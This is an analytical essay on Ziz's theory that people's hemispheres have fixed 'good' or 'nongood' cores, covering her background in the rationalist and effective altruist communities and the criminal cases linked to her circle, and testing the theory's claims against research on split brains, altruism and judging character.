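# Ziz's theory of good and nongood people

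## Who Ziz is and where the theory came from

Ziz is the name under which Jack LaSota, a computer engineer by training, wrote Sinceriously, a blog about motivation, ethics and the future of artificial intelligence. The blog set out Ziz's theory that only a small share of people have altruistic values at their core, that the rest are "nongood", and that nothing can change a person from one kind to the other. Ziz put most of the people who work on the dangers of AI among the nongood. Ziz developed the theory over roughly seven years in and around two overlapping communities centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, first as a donor and finally as a protester.

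### The communities

The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. They study how people reason badly and try to do better, and many of them believe that a machine far more intelligent than any human could end human history or take control of it. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Some take well-paid jobs so they can give away much of their salary, which they call earning to give. Many people belong to both groups, and concern about AI risk is a large part of what the groups share.

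Ziz's story involves two organisations that worked closely together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, looked for mathematical ways to make a superintelligent machine pursue goals that are good for people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making, some of them for people who might go on to work on AI safety.

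Much of the discussion in these circles was about the "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single agent that controls the world's future. If a superintelligent AI becomes a singleton, its values determine everything that comes after, and the values of whoever builds it do so indirectly. Ziz's theory starts from that worry.

### From donor to protester

Ziz came to AI through animal ethics, as she describes in *Net Negative*, a long autobiographical post on Sinceriously. She was a vegan before she heard of AI risk, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, introduced her to LessWrong. She wanted to know how to make a coming superintelligence benefit all sentient life. Most people were indifferent to the animals they ate, and she did not trust people that indifferent to create a universe that was good on balance. She considered whether a destroyed world might be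 better than one in which humans "build hell across the stars". That idea comes from negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Ziz writes that she never held this view and that she decided to "side with" humanity.

In 2012 she began donating to MIRI. She also answered a public invitation from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, to talk about how to improve the outcome, and asked whether she should retrain as a researcher or earn to give as an engineer. As Ziz remembers it, Salamon advised her to go to graduate school, find a co-founder there, drop out and earn to give through startups. Ziz went, but she found no co-founder and left after a master's degree. At a CFAR workshop she attended, Salamon told her that she could be strategically important.

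Two years later she heard Yudkowsky lecture on inadequate equilibria, situations in which a system stays broken because nobody inside it gains by fixing it. His recipe for finding startup ideas was to look for something broken in the world and check it against a list of things a newcomer cannot fix, such as regulation, network effects and markets where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. If nothing on the list explained the problem, perhaps nobody capable had thought of the solution. He said one did not need a theory of why everyone else had missed it; "I dunno" was an honest answer. When Ziz applied to startups in 2015, looking for a job that would bring her to the Bay Area, she applied this test to their business models. Someone who extends this reasoning beyond business can conclude that nearly everyone around them is wrong without having to explain how they came to be wrong, and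 Ziz needed a good deal of that confidence for her later theory.

Around this time she went through what she calls her journey to the dark side, after which her thoughts became "less constrained". She started to look for her comparative advantage, meaning whatever she could do for the world that others could not or would not. She already reasoned in terms of good and evil. Many AI theorists accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Ziz thought this was not completely true, because some powers suit only some goals. For example, a power that created universes full of torture as a side effect would be usable for evil but, in practice, not for good.

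She concluded that the power open only to good was a particular kind of sacrifice. Other people would die for a cause, she thought, but they expected honour or heaven in return, whereas she would give up her honour too and risk prison. In this spirit, she spent a couple of weeks planning a startup that would in effect legalise prostitution by treating each encounter as the filming of pornography. She says she still thought of herself then as "not that unique" and as expendable. She wrote this account years later, and the post contains bracketed remarks in her later vocabulary, so some of the neat division between good and evil may be hindsight.

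In 2016 CFAR accepted Ziz for its Workshop on AI Safety Strategy. Participants prepared by reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. At the workshop they sat in "Hamming circles", where the group spends twenty minutes on the most important problem in one person's life, and in "doom circles", where everyone tells each member, bluntly but with compassion, why that member is doomed. Ziz said she was doomed to succeed too late, because even if she earned ten million dollars to give away within ten years, the world would still be destroyed.

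She took the startup plan to someone the post calls Person A, who told her that if AI alignment became associated with anything disreputable, the movement would lose the legitimacy it needed to coordinate the people building AI. Ziz dropped the plan. She left thinking that her hosts understood politics and publicity better than she did, but that Person A was too cautious for someone who gave the world such poor odds, and that the institution as a whole lacked any habit of "actually trying". Her view of herself had also changed. Person A had told her that her efforts would probably do more harm than good, and she had told another person there that, among people who had any idea what determined the future, she was basically alone with her values.

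The fullest connected account of the next few years comes from an opponent, Mojave, whose page *The Zizians* was put up to warn people away from Ziz. It describes a project called Rationalist Fleet. The plan was to escape Bay Area rents by living on boats, so that people could spend their time studying and still be close to the community, but it did not go well. According to Mojave, Sinceriously began as a self-improvement column about motivation and habits and turned into a platform for Ziz's ethical and social theories. Her posts grew more bitter as life in the Bay Area wore her down, and in the latest ones she accused MIRI and CFAR of serious wrongdoing. Mojave reports those accusations without testing them.

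A disagreement about human values underlay the quarrel. MIRI treated the question of what humans value, and so of what an AI should aim at, as difficult and open. In Mojave's telling, Ziz and her friends thought that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had more or less answered it two centuries ago, and that an honest person who followed his reasoning would become an uncompromising vegan. To them, MIRI's research looked like a way of putting off an unwelcome conclusion. The chronology in *Net Negative* suggests that at least the moral part of the theory was more than a grudge against two organisations, since by her own account Ziz did not trust meat-eaters with the future even before she gave MIRI any money. The quarrel may well have helped her move from "most people do not care about animals" to "these colleagues are nongood".

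In 2019 CFAR held an alumni reunion at Camp Meeker, north of San Francisco. Police turned arriving guests away because five people in black robes and masks had occupied the venue. The police were following their procedure for a mass shooting and had brought a SWAT team and a helicopter. According to eyewitnesses whom Mojave does not name, the five screamed at the officers around them. They turned out to be unarmed. Police arrested four of them, including Ziz, and let the fifth go without charges. The group had brought a leaflet for the alumni, which Mojave takes as a sign that the accusations were only part of the motive.

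Mojave also guesses that the screaming came from the group's reading of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had developed. The theory holds that an agent should choose a general strategy and not just the best act for the moment, because other people respond to the kind of agent they expect to meet. Mojave writes that Ziz's circle concluded that one must never surrender, because giving in to threats invites more of them, while always fighting back deters people from making them. Mojave objects that this works only for someone who can make a fight hard enough on the other side to deter it, which five unarmed people facing a SWAT team cannot. The explanation fits what happened, but Mojave admits it is speculation.

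### The deaths and the criminal cases

Six people died between 2022 and January 2025 in events that the authorities connect with people around Ziz. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges in 3 states* (2026) gives the sequence. Emma Borhanian died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. Richard and Rita Zajko died in a shooting at their Pennsylvania home in December 2022. Lind was killed in January 2025, and days later the border agent David Maland and a passenger, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont. Seven people face charges. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania brought theirs only in June 2026 (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) and Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal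 prosecution* (2026) follow the Vermont and Maryland cases into the autumn of 2026. None of the charges they report against LaSota is for a killing, and none of these reports records a verdict in any of the cases below.

| Defendant | Charge | Plea or response | Latest reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty; no response reported from Leatham | Early 2026: trial postponed several times; Dao's case paused for competency hearings | WHYY |
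| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind in 2025 | None reported | Early 2026: awaiting trial | WHYY |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, with a possible death sentence | Not guilty | September 2026: before trial; next hearing set for 23 November | Keays |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary and conspiracy over the deaths of her parents | Denies any involvement; no plea reported | June 2026: newly charged | ABC News |
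| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Maryland state charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession | No pleas reported | June 2026: still open | ABC News |
| LaSota | Federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive | Has asked the court to dismiss it | November 2026: will represent herself | Fenton |

### What "Zizian" means

Outsiders coined the word "Zizian" and use it loosely. Mojave applies it to people who endorse Ziz's ideas and are friends with one another, and counted at least nine of them. Police and newspapers use it for members of a cultlike group with ties to killings. The second meaning spread quickly. Brandon Jeffries, the Maryland state trooper who made the 2025 arrests, testified that a dispatcher had told him about an Associated Press article on the six deaths, published the day before. His report then described the three people he arrested as having ties with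 "the Zizians Cult", according to WHYY.

LaSota's lawyers wrote in court filings that she does not use the term "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Blank's lawyer argued that the people Blank was with when police arrested him were not a reason to keep him in jail. Whatever the courts decide, a person can read Sinceriously with sympathy and have nothing to do with any crime. The label "Zizian" in a police report is also poor evidence of what a defendant thinks about good and nongood cores.

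### How reliable the sources are

The best evidence of what Ziz believed is the blog Sinceriously, which readers now reach through archives and mirrors. Ziz gives private meanings to ordinary words, including "good", and Mojave remarks that many people find the blog nearly impossible to read. So a lot of what circulates about the theory is someone else's summary.

The posts are weaker as a record of events. Ziz begins *Net Negative* by warning that her memories are old and "frayed", and that she has guessed at the order of some events. The workshop also had a confidentiality rule that let participants repeat what people said but not who said it, so the post refers to people as Person A, Person B and Person C, and an outsider can't easily ask them for their side.

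Mojave has the opposite bias. *The Zizians* states that its purpose is to tell readers not to join, and it calls Ziz a master manipulator. Its gravest accusations rest on unnamed informants, and it offers no proof of them. It is more useful on doctrine, because it quotes Sinceriously at length and readers can compare the quotations with Mojave's interpretation. It treats the 2019 protest as the latest news and mentions none of the six deaths, so Mojave very probably wrote it before them and, unlike much of the later commentary, did not interpret the blog in light of the killings.

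The news reports are the right source for charges and dates. For the events behind the charges, they rely on police and prosecutors, partly because most of the defence lawyers and families declined to comment or did not reply. They give the ideas a single line, about radical beliefs on veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, and leave out the theory of good and nongood people. Forum posts on LessWrong fill some of that gap. A few of their writers had met Ziz and others had read the blog closely, but they disagree about whether the ideas are coherent.

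## How the theory sorts people into types

Ziz divides every mind into a "core" and "structure". The core holds what a person really values and chooses a strategy for getting it. Structure is what the core builds to carry out that strategy, including habits, skills, a career, a self-image and the principles a person would claim to hold. A core that wanted status might build a lot of structure around charity because the neighbours admire charity, and drop that structure if they stopped admiring it. Only the core counts morally, according to Mojave, and when Ziz writes "person" she means a core, not a whole human being.

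On this view, donations and years of work on AI safety don't prove that someone is good, because both could be structure serving something else. Ziz can therefore call a generous person nongood without disputing anything that person has done.

### Two cores in one head

Ziz holds that every human has two cores, one in each hemisphere of the brain. Viliam, a LessWrong contributor, quotes her definitions in a critique, *Two hemispheres*. In them she says that each hemisphere has nearly everything a human mind has, and that the two can differ in values and gender and often interfere with each other's thinking. She also says, and means literally, that they "often desire to kill each other".

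Ziz did not work out the theory alone. Gwen Danielson, who founded Rationalist Fleet with her and broke with her in 2022, claims the hemisphere theory as their own work in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*. Danielson says the theory is still unpublished and complains that the versions online distort it. Danielson may still publish a more defensible version.

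According to Mojave's summary, a nongood core has a filter that releases its full agency, meaning all its intelligence and determination, only when its own survival or its offspring are at stake. For anything else it makes a partial effort. Sometimes the filter breaks, and the result is a good core, which can pursue a stranger's welfare as hard as other people pursue their own. The theory thus treats goodness as a kind of malfunction, which explains why it would be rare, since evolution should favour animals that save their best efforts for themselves and their young. But evolutionary theory also has well-known explanations for helping siblings, allies and people who may return the favour, and a filter with only two settings doesn't account for that help.

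In the theory, each person has two cores, one per hemisphere, and each core is either good or nongood. This gives three main types: a nongood person has no good cores, a single good person has one, and a double good person has two. Mojave writes that single goods have limited altruistic agency and that only double goods have it in full.

The glossary also has terms for which hemisphere is good. "Left good" means anyone with a good left hemisphere, including double goods, while "left-only good" means that the right hemisphere is nongood. "Right good" and "right-only good" work the same way. Ziz says that good left hemispheres lean towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and good right hemispheres towards "praxis", by which she seems to mean living out one's principles directly. She also says that right goods are very common among animal rights people. The entries give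 no evidence for these claims.

"Nongood" covers both the indifferent and the malicious. In her post *Neutral and Evil*, Ziz describes an evil person as typically a neutral one who has become better at optimising and no longer needs to believe their own propaganda. She advises such readers to aim for "lawful evil" and stay able to cooperate with others. A commenter under Danielson's post who had taken notes on the blog reports that Ziz eventually replaced "nongood" with "cancer". Danielson says that after 2019 Ziz came to treat any moral flaw as a sign that a person would end up wholly committed to evil, but thinks Ziz never quite believed this.

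### Rejecting morality in order to be good

Ziz tells readers of her blog, Sinceriously, not to have a moral theory. "Never do the right thing because it's the right thing," she writes in *My Journey to the Dark Side*, and she tells them to handle the concept of the right thing as though it were radioactive. This advice is consistent with her sorting people by goodness, because it follows from the split between core and structure.

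In Ziz's theory, morality in the ordinary sense is structure. People learn it from their society, and Ziz thought hers had corrupted all its moral concepts, since it approved of what she saw as mass killing. Someone who acts well out of duty therefore lets that society control their behaviour. Her remedy is to drop the rules and let the core's own concern for others drive behaviour directly. A good core loses nothing by this because it already has that concern, but a nongood core that follows the same advice just gets better at being selfish. Danielson gives a similar explanation for Ziz's fondness for the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, saying that Ziz wanted to combine the altruism of the Jedi with the passion of the Sith and believed that power reveals what a person already is.

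For a while Ziz went further and called herself a villain. She explains in *Net Negative* that she feared society could use any reluctance to be at odds with it to pull her back. She also looked for other errors in conventional morality. When she disagreed with one rule, she looked for related rules, treated their opposites as suggestions, and kept going until she had traced all the connections. The method's weakness is that good rules can be related to bad ones, but she didn't apply it blindly. When Person A asked whether it would permit sex with children, she said no, because a child can no more consent to sex with an adult than she could consent to a superintelligence able to talk her into anything.

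Ziz later reclaimed the word "good". In a passage that Mojave quotes, she says her values match the word about as well as language allows, and that if other people build meat-eating into its standard meaning, "I won’t let them claim this word". Mojave sees this as a trick of loaded language, but ethical reformers have often argued that their opponents misuse a moral word. Readers who forget that Ziz changed the meaning may mistake "most people are nongood" for a discovery about cruelty, when it follows in large part from her definition.

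### Why animals are the test

The theory uses concern for animals to sort people because animals can't repay kindness. A person may be kind to neighbours for the sake of reputation, and to strangers because they might one day return the kindness. These motives hardly apply to a pig in a shed. Ziz reasoned that if a core cares about every being that can feel, that care should extend to animals, even though society doesn't reward it and sometimes ridicules it.

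She also thought the answer was easy to find. She told Person A that moral progress was "completely predictable" and that Bentham had foreseen most of it, including concern for animals. In a comment under her own post, Ziz rejects Mojave's claim that her circle simply took over Bentham's ethics, saying she never thought pleasure was all that mattered. She meant that you didn't need an especially good theory to get ahead of your culture, but "you had to be trying at all". By that argument, a clever adult who still eats meat has shown a lack of interest, and further reasoning is unlikely to help.

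The rationalists seemed to Ziz to confirm her theory. When she compared eating animals to eating human babies, some of them accepted that eating babies would be all right too, as long as the babies were not somebody else's property. It frightened her that Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to use "sentient" (able to feel) to mean "sapient" (able to reason as humans do), which would exclude most animals. The rationalists were the people most likely to influence what an AI would care about. She classed even Yudkowsky as single good.

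*Net Negative* describes three cases that complicate the test. Brian Tomasik passes it easily, yet Ziz said that he did not share her values because he cared only about preventing bad things and not about good ones. Person A had been a vegetarian but went back to eating meat to have the energy to work on AI risk, reasoning that the future contains astronomically many lives. Ziz could not fault this reasoning, and her own morality, so far as she could explain it, implied that Person A was right. Ziz herself had once killed four ants in a bathtub because she needed a shower before work. She was unsure whether ants feel anything, but she treated them as four possible people and concluded that being late or unwashed would do the world more harm. If someone with a good core may kill for the greater good, then a meat-eater with the right calculation may be good too, and diet alone cannot show whether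 a person is good.

Ziz's standard for full goodness is stricter than veganism. She claims never to have done wrong deliberately, and adds that "if you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil". Nearly everyone fails that standard. Most effective altruists would say they fail it too, since their movement asks people to do much more than usual but has never asked for moral perfection. Ziz can therefore conclude that most of them are nongood while knowing very little about them.

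### The numbers

Mojave reports that about 95% of the population is nongood, about 5% is single good and 0.25% is double good, and adds that Ziz "seems to believe" each hemisphere is good or nongood independently of the other. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100%, which might be rounding, but the larger problem is that they don't fit independence. If each hemisphere had a 5% chance of being good, 0.25% of people would be double good, but about 9.5% would be single good and about 90% would be nongood.

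If each hemisphere has a 5% chance of being good, the chance that both are good is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is Mojave's figure for double goods. The chance that neither is good is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. That leaves 9.5% of people with exactly one good hemisphere, nearly twice the reported share. If instead 5% of people have at least one good hemisphere, each hemisphere's chance must be about 2.5%, and double goods make up roughly 0.06% of the population, or about one person in 1,600.

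| Type | As Mojave reports | 5% chance per hemisphere | 5% of people have a good hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nongood | 95% | 90.25% | 95% |
| Single good | 5% | 9.5% | 4.94% |
| Double good | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.06% |

The most likely explanation is that Mojave confused cores with people, introducing the 95% as the share of *cores* that are nongood and then treating it as a share of the population. Applied to cores, the 95% gives the middle column. The reported shares of single and double goods are also possible if a person's two hemispheres are not independent. A good hemisphere would then have about a 9% chance of a good partner, compared with under 3% for hemispheres in general. Such a correlation would not be very surprising, since the two hemispheres share the same genes and childhood.

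None of this arithmetic rests on data, and nobody appears to have counted how many people are of each type. Ziz gives no population figures in *Net Negative*, and neither do the glossary entries that Viliam quotes. Mojave cites no post of hers for the percentages, so they are an opponent's report of what she believed. She did think there were other double goods, since she mentions them in the plural.

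### Is there a person in each hemisphere?

The best evidence for the idea comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres between the hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. From the early 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested a small series of these patients in California. When they flashed a picture to the left of where a patient was looking, it went to the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. The patient would say that nothing had appeared, but their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, would pick out the matching object. Sperry concluded that the operation had left each patient with two conscious minds.

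One case comes even closer to Ziz's claim about values. In *A divided mind* (1977), Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga described a teenage boy, P.S., whose right hemisphere could spell out answers with letter tiles. When asked what job he wanted, he said aloud that he would be a draughtsman, but his right hemisphere spelled "automobile race". The result is striking, but it comes from one patient, and a difference over careers is much smaller than the one Ziz claims, in which one hemisphere cares about all sentient life and the other cares about nobody.

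Later work has made even the surgical cases less clear. Yair Pinto and colleagues, in *Split brain* (2017), tested two patients with a fully cut corpus callosum. Both could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of vision, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. Gazzaniga and others replied that cues might be passing between the hemispheres, through small movements for example, and that two patients are too few to settle the question.

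Ziz, however, was writing about people who have never had the operation. About 200 million fibres connect their hemispheres, and a small fraction of these seems to be enough to keep the two sides working together. Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned adults after surgery and found that where the surgeon had spared about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum, activity in the two hemispheres was still coordinated much as in an intact brain. So even if Sperry was right about split brains, that is no reason to think an intact brain contains two people.

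Viliam argues that cutting the corpus callosum may create a division that was not there before. He compares it to the injury of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Nobody supposes that the impulsive Gage had been hiding inside the responsible one. The injury made a new personality out of what remained of the old. The analogy doesn't prove that the hidden persons are absent, but it removes the main reason for believing in them.

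Viliam also disputes the popular idea that the left brain is logical and the right brain creative. The main language areas are on the left in over 95% of right-handed people, but the right hemisphere handles tone, sarcasm and the thread of a long story, so a conversation needs both. Multiple personalities don't support the theory either. People with dissociative identity disorder often have three or more alternate personalities, which can't map one to one onto two hemispheres, and each personality generally uses both sides of the brain.

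Ziz's circle believed they had direct evidence from "unihemispheric sleep", in which one half of the brain supposedly sleeps while the other stays awake. Mojave describes a procedure that depends on keeping one eye open and the other shut. Viliam answers that closing one eye can't put one hemisphere to sleep, because each human eye sends signals to both. The anatomy is right, but the objection may not apply to the method the circle used, because a commenter on Viliam's post reports that an associate of Ziz says Mojave made the exercise up. With any method, a tired person who has been told to expect two inner people may well find two, and Viliam thinks this is dissociation under social pressure.

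Danielson still calls their two hemispheres by separate names and reports that both are in good health. There is no reason to doubt that this is how Danielson experiences it. Most people have wanted two incompatible things, and some feel this as an argument between two voices, but they can't tell from the feeling where in the brain the voices are.

### Is goodness a fixed trait of a few?

Ziz called goodness a "permanent attribute". According to the commenter who took notes on the blog, she based this on experiments on herself and on "examining a few other people". In other posts she wrote as if each core had chosen its side in some order of events before the person's actual life. The commenter couldn't make sense of this, and Ziz never published the essay meant to explain it.

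If altruism came in two kinds, measurements of it should fall into two clumps. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger. Christoph Engel pooled over a hundred papers on the game in *Dictator games* (2011). Players gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money evenly and 5% gave everything. The last group is the right size to be Ziz's good people, but many players gave amounts in between. People also gave more when the recipient seemed to deserve it, so the same person might fall into a different group with a different recipient.

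Giving a kidney to a stranger is a tougher test of altruism than giving away a few dollars of an experimenter's money. Abigail Marsh and colleagues, in *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), compared 19 people who had done so with 20 who had not. The donors had on average a larger right amygdala, a region involved in recognising fear, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Psychopaths tend to show the reverse. Marsh takes this to mean that caring runs along a continuum, with psychopaths at one end, extraordinary altruists at the other and most people somewhere between. The study can't show whether the donors were born that way, because there were so few of them and they were all scanned after donating. It gives Ziz's theory some support, since unusual altruists do seem to differ from other people in ways that go deeper than manners, but it doesn't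 show a sharp line between good and nongood people.

*Beliefs about humanity, not higher power, predict extraordinary altruism* (Amormino and colleagues, 2022) compared questionnaire answers from 56 such donors and 75 similar people who had not donated. The donors were less likely to believe that some people are truly evil, even after the researchers controlled for empathy and religion. This does not refute Ziz, since altruists can be wrong about human nature. But people who have made a large sacrifice to help a stranger seem less drawn than others to the view that some people are beyond redemption, a view Ziz treated as a sign of seeing people clearly.

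There is also some evidence that altruism can change. Helen Weng and colleagues, in *Compassion training alters altruism and neural responses to suffering* (2013), randomly assigned 41 adults to practice either compassion or reinterpreting their own upsetting memories for half an hour a day over two weeks. Participants then played a game in which they watched one player treat another unfairly. The compassion group spent nearly twice as much of their own money as the other group to correct the unfairness. The sample was small, the sums were a dollar or so, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

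Ziz could reply that all of these studies measure structure. A nongood core might give away money or a kidney for the sake of how it looks, and two weeks of meditation might teach it a new habit. No experiment can rule that out, because the theory doesn't specify any behaviour that a nongood core could never produce. But if "nongood" covers someone who donated a kidney to a stranger and then ate meat, the word no longer helps anyone predict what that person will do.

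Danielson once believed this part of the theory but gave it up. After leaving Ziz, they moved to a small town, where they deeply distrusted anyone who was not vegan but hid this to get by. The neighbours ate meat, yet they were repeatedly kind to Danielson, who could not trace this to any selfish motive. Danielson also describes their own right hemisphere recovering over several years from "extreme degradation" to joy and compassion. A defender of the theory could say that the hemisphere had been good all along and was only damaged. Still, few people knew the doctrine better than Danielson, and the neighbours' kindness was enough to make Danielson rethink it.

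### Readers who keep half of it

Some LessWrong readers with no sympathy for Ziz's circle still find the first step useful. One, who calls the group a cult, wrote that Ziz's account of core and structure was very close to their own view of how a deeper self relates to the story it tells about itself. Another agreed that many beliefs that drive behaviour are social strategies and have little to do with the reasons people give. But this reader found "the whole hemisphere thing" unconvincing and suspected that Ziz's moral certainty was itself an emotional strategy she had not noticed.

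That half holds up well without the rest. It is a version of the old idea that people deceive themselves about their motives, and it doesn't depend on any claim about anatomy. Without the claim about hemispheres, though, "single good" just describes someone with mixed motives, and almost everyone has those. The first of these readers also didn't mind failing Ziz's test. They cared about some people far more than others, thought going vegan on their own was probably not worth the trouble, and supposed that this made them evil in her terms. They would happily have voted to make the whole world vegan, though, including themselves.

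## Judging who is good: spectral sight and its errors

Ziz claimed that she could tell whether a person was good or nongood. She called this ability "spectral sight", meaning that she could see past social appearances to people's real motives and values, and she wrote a post about it, *Spectral Sight and Good*. The details here come from secondary sources: a reader's notes on the comments under that post, her critics' descriptions, and passages in which her circle applied the idea to particular people.

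### What Ziz claimed to see

Spectral sight is supposed to reveal the core underneath the structure, one hemisphere at a time. *Two hemispheres* quotes an example from *Case study: CFAR*, an essay Danielson wrote after the 2019 protest. Danielson writes that whatever else one opponent says, "I know what his right hemisphere’s bottom line is." On LessWrong, a "bottom line" is a conclusion someone reached before looking for arguments. So Danielson claimed to know what half of this man's brain had decided, and treated what he said as irrelevant.

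Evidence of a person's core could include how they treated animals and what they did once they had power. Mojave adds the sleep practice, which was supposed to show which traits belonged to which hemisphere.

Her reasons for thinking the ability rare are less clear, but they may come from her reading. Danielson says Ziz introduced them to *The Gervais Principle*, a series of essays by Venkatesh Rao that uses the television comedy *The Office* to explain how companies work. In Rao's scheme, a few "sociopaths" understand that the organisation runs on power, while everyone else believes a comforting story about it. If society works the same way, most people have a reason not to look closely. Danielson now thinks adopting Rao's ideas was one of two slight mistakes in Ziz's early thinking.

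### How well people judge strangers

Honesty is the easiest kind of character judgement to study, because an experimenter who tells some participants to lie knows who lied. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from nearly 25,000 judges with no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of the true statements but caught only 47% of the lies.

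Ziz claimed to be better than an average judge, though. Bond and DePaulo looked for unusually gifted judges in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which covered 247 samples. People differed very little in skill, and the top scorers did no better than luck would produce among so many judges. Judges' confidence was also nearly unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.04 in *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* (1997), by DePaulo and colleagues.

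People are somewhat better at judging generosity. Detlef Fetchenhauer, Ton Groothuis and Julia Pradel (2010), in *Not only states but traits*, showed judges silent 20-second clips of strangers and asked how each stranger had behaved in a money-sharing task. The clips were filmed in a setting unrelated to altruism, yet the judges guessed better than chance. A photograph seems to give too little information. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, paid 397 students across two studies to judge faces accurately, and found no relation between the students' judgements and how trustworthy the people pictured were.

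Conversation helps more. In *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then decided privately, with money at stake, whether to cooperate with or cheat each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. About 74% of the decisions were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time and predictions of cheating 57% of the time, so people had learned something about their partners. But those figures imply that about 60% of the cheating came from partners who were expected to cooperate.

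Ziz judged some people she had known for years, which ought to have helped her. *Spotting altruistic dictator game players and mingling with them* (Pradel, Harald Euler and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found that school pupils could guess better than chance how much their classmates would give away. They were more accurate about friends and classmates they disliked than about those they had no feelings about. But predicting how much money someone will give away is much easier than identifying permanent values in each half of a brain, as Ziz tried to do.

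Nobody has tested Ziz's own accuracy, and the anecdotes give reason to doubt it. Danielson says that Ziz had "deeply and naively trusted" many people in the rationalist community, and that her earlier models of human behaviour did not predict what happened. Danielson, who admits to speculating, defends Ziz by blaming the later violence on other people in the circle, and says that one of her housemates used the theory to channel "a complicated malice". If that is right, Ziz lived with a malicious person and either didn't notice the malice or didn't act on it.

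There is also some doubt about whether Ziz heard or remembered people's words correctly, and if she didn't, she would also have misjudged what they meant. In the comments under *my journey to the dark side*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with one of Ziz's own, someone she had quoted denies having said or implied the words she attributed to them. They thought they might have said that a defamation suit could be a last resort against somebody who was obviously making things up, and believed that most of Ziz's "quotes" came from distorting sentences like that. The conversation was more than three years old by then, so either person's memory could be wrong.

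### Why rarity makes the verdicts unreliable

Even a much better judge than those in the experiments would struggle, because the theory makes good people so rare. Assume a judge who recognises 80% of good people and wrongly passes 20% of the rest. These figures are invented for the example, and they are generous. If *g* is the share of good people in the population, *h* the share of them that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of everyone else that the judge wrongly passes, then the share of passed people who really are good is

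*gh* / (*gh* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The table applies this to 10,000 people, using the population shares that Mojave attributes to Ziz. It also includes a judge who spots good people as well as Bond and DePaulo's average judge spotted true statements, and so passes 61% of good people and 53% of the others.

| Judge | Share who are good | Good people passed | Others passed | Share of those passed who are good |
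|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed judge | 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Assumed judge | 0.25% (double good) | 20 | 1,995 | 1% |
| Average judge of honesty | 5% | 305 | 5,035 | 6% |
| Average judge of honesty | 0.25% (double good) | 15 | 5,287 | 0.3% |

So when the assumed judge says someone is double good, the judge is wrong about 99 times in 100. To be right half the time, the judge would have to pass only 20 of the 9,975 people who aren't double good, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. None of the studies above found a rate nearly that low.

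The verdict "nongood" looks far more reliable. When 5% of people are good, the assumed judge gives it to 7,700 people and is right about 7,600 of them, or nearly 99%. The other 100 are good people, out of 500 in total. But someone who called everyone nongood without looking at them would be right 95% of the time, so a person who mostly gives that verdict could feel very perceptive while having no special insight.

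A defender of Ziz could fairly object that she didn't judge people on one impression, and that evidence accumulates. The assumed judge is four times as likely to pass a good person as anyone else, so each independent pass multiplies the odds that the person is good by four. The odds that a random person is double good start at 1 to 399. Four passes in a row would still leave them below even, and a fifth would raise them to about 5 to 2. But repeated impressions of the same person may not be independent. If Ziz took to someone because they talked passionately about animals, a second conversation about animals would probably impress her for the same reason.

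Ziz also wasn't judging random people. If half of the committed vegans who sought her out had a good hemisphere, 80% of those the assumed judge passed would have one. Most of that improvement comes from who sought her out. Knowing that half of them were good would also require a reliable way to tell who is good, which is what is in question.

### Why mistakes would go unnoticed

In the lie-detection experiments, the researchers could check whether each judgment was right. Nobody can check a judgment about someone's core, because the theory makes the core both hidden and fixed. If a person Ziz had called good later behaved badly, she could conclude that they had been nongood all along. If a person she had called nongood behaved well, she could attribute it to structure. She might revise her opinion of someone, but no result could show that her method was at fault.

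The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions when their surroundings contain regular cues and they get enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Nurses can learn to recognise infections this way because they soon find out whether a patient has one. People who suspect that someone has a nongood right hemisphere never find out whether they were right, so they have less reason to trust their intuition.

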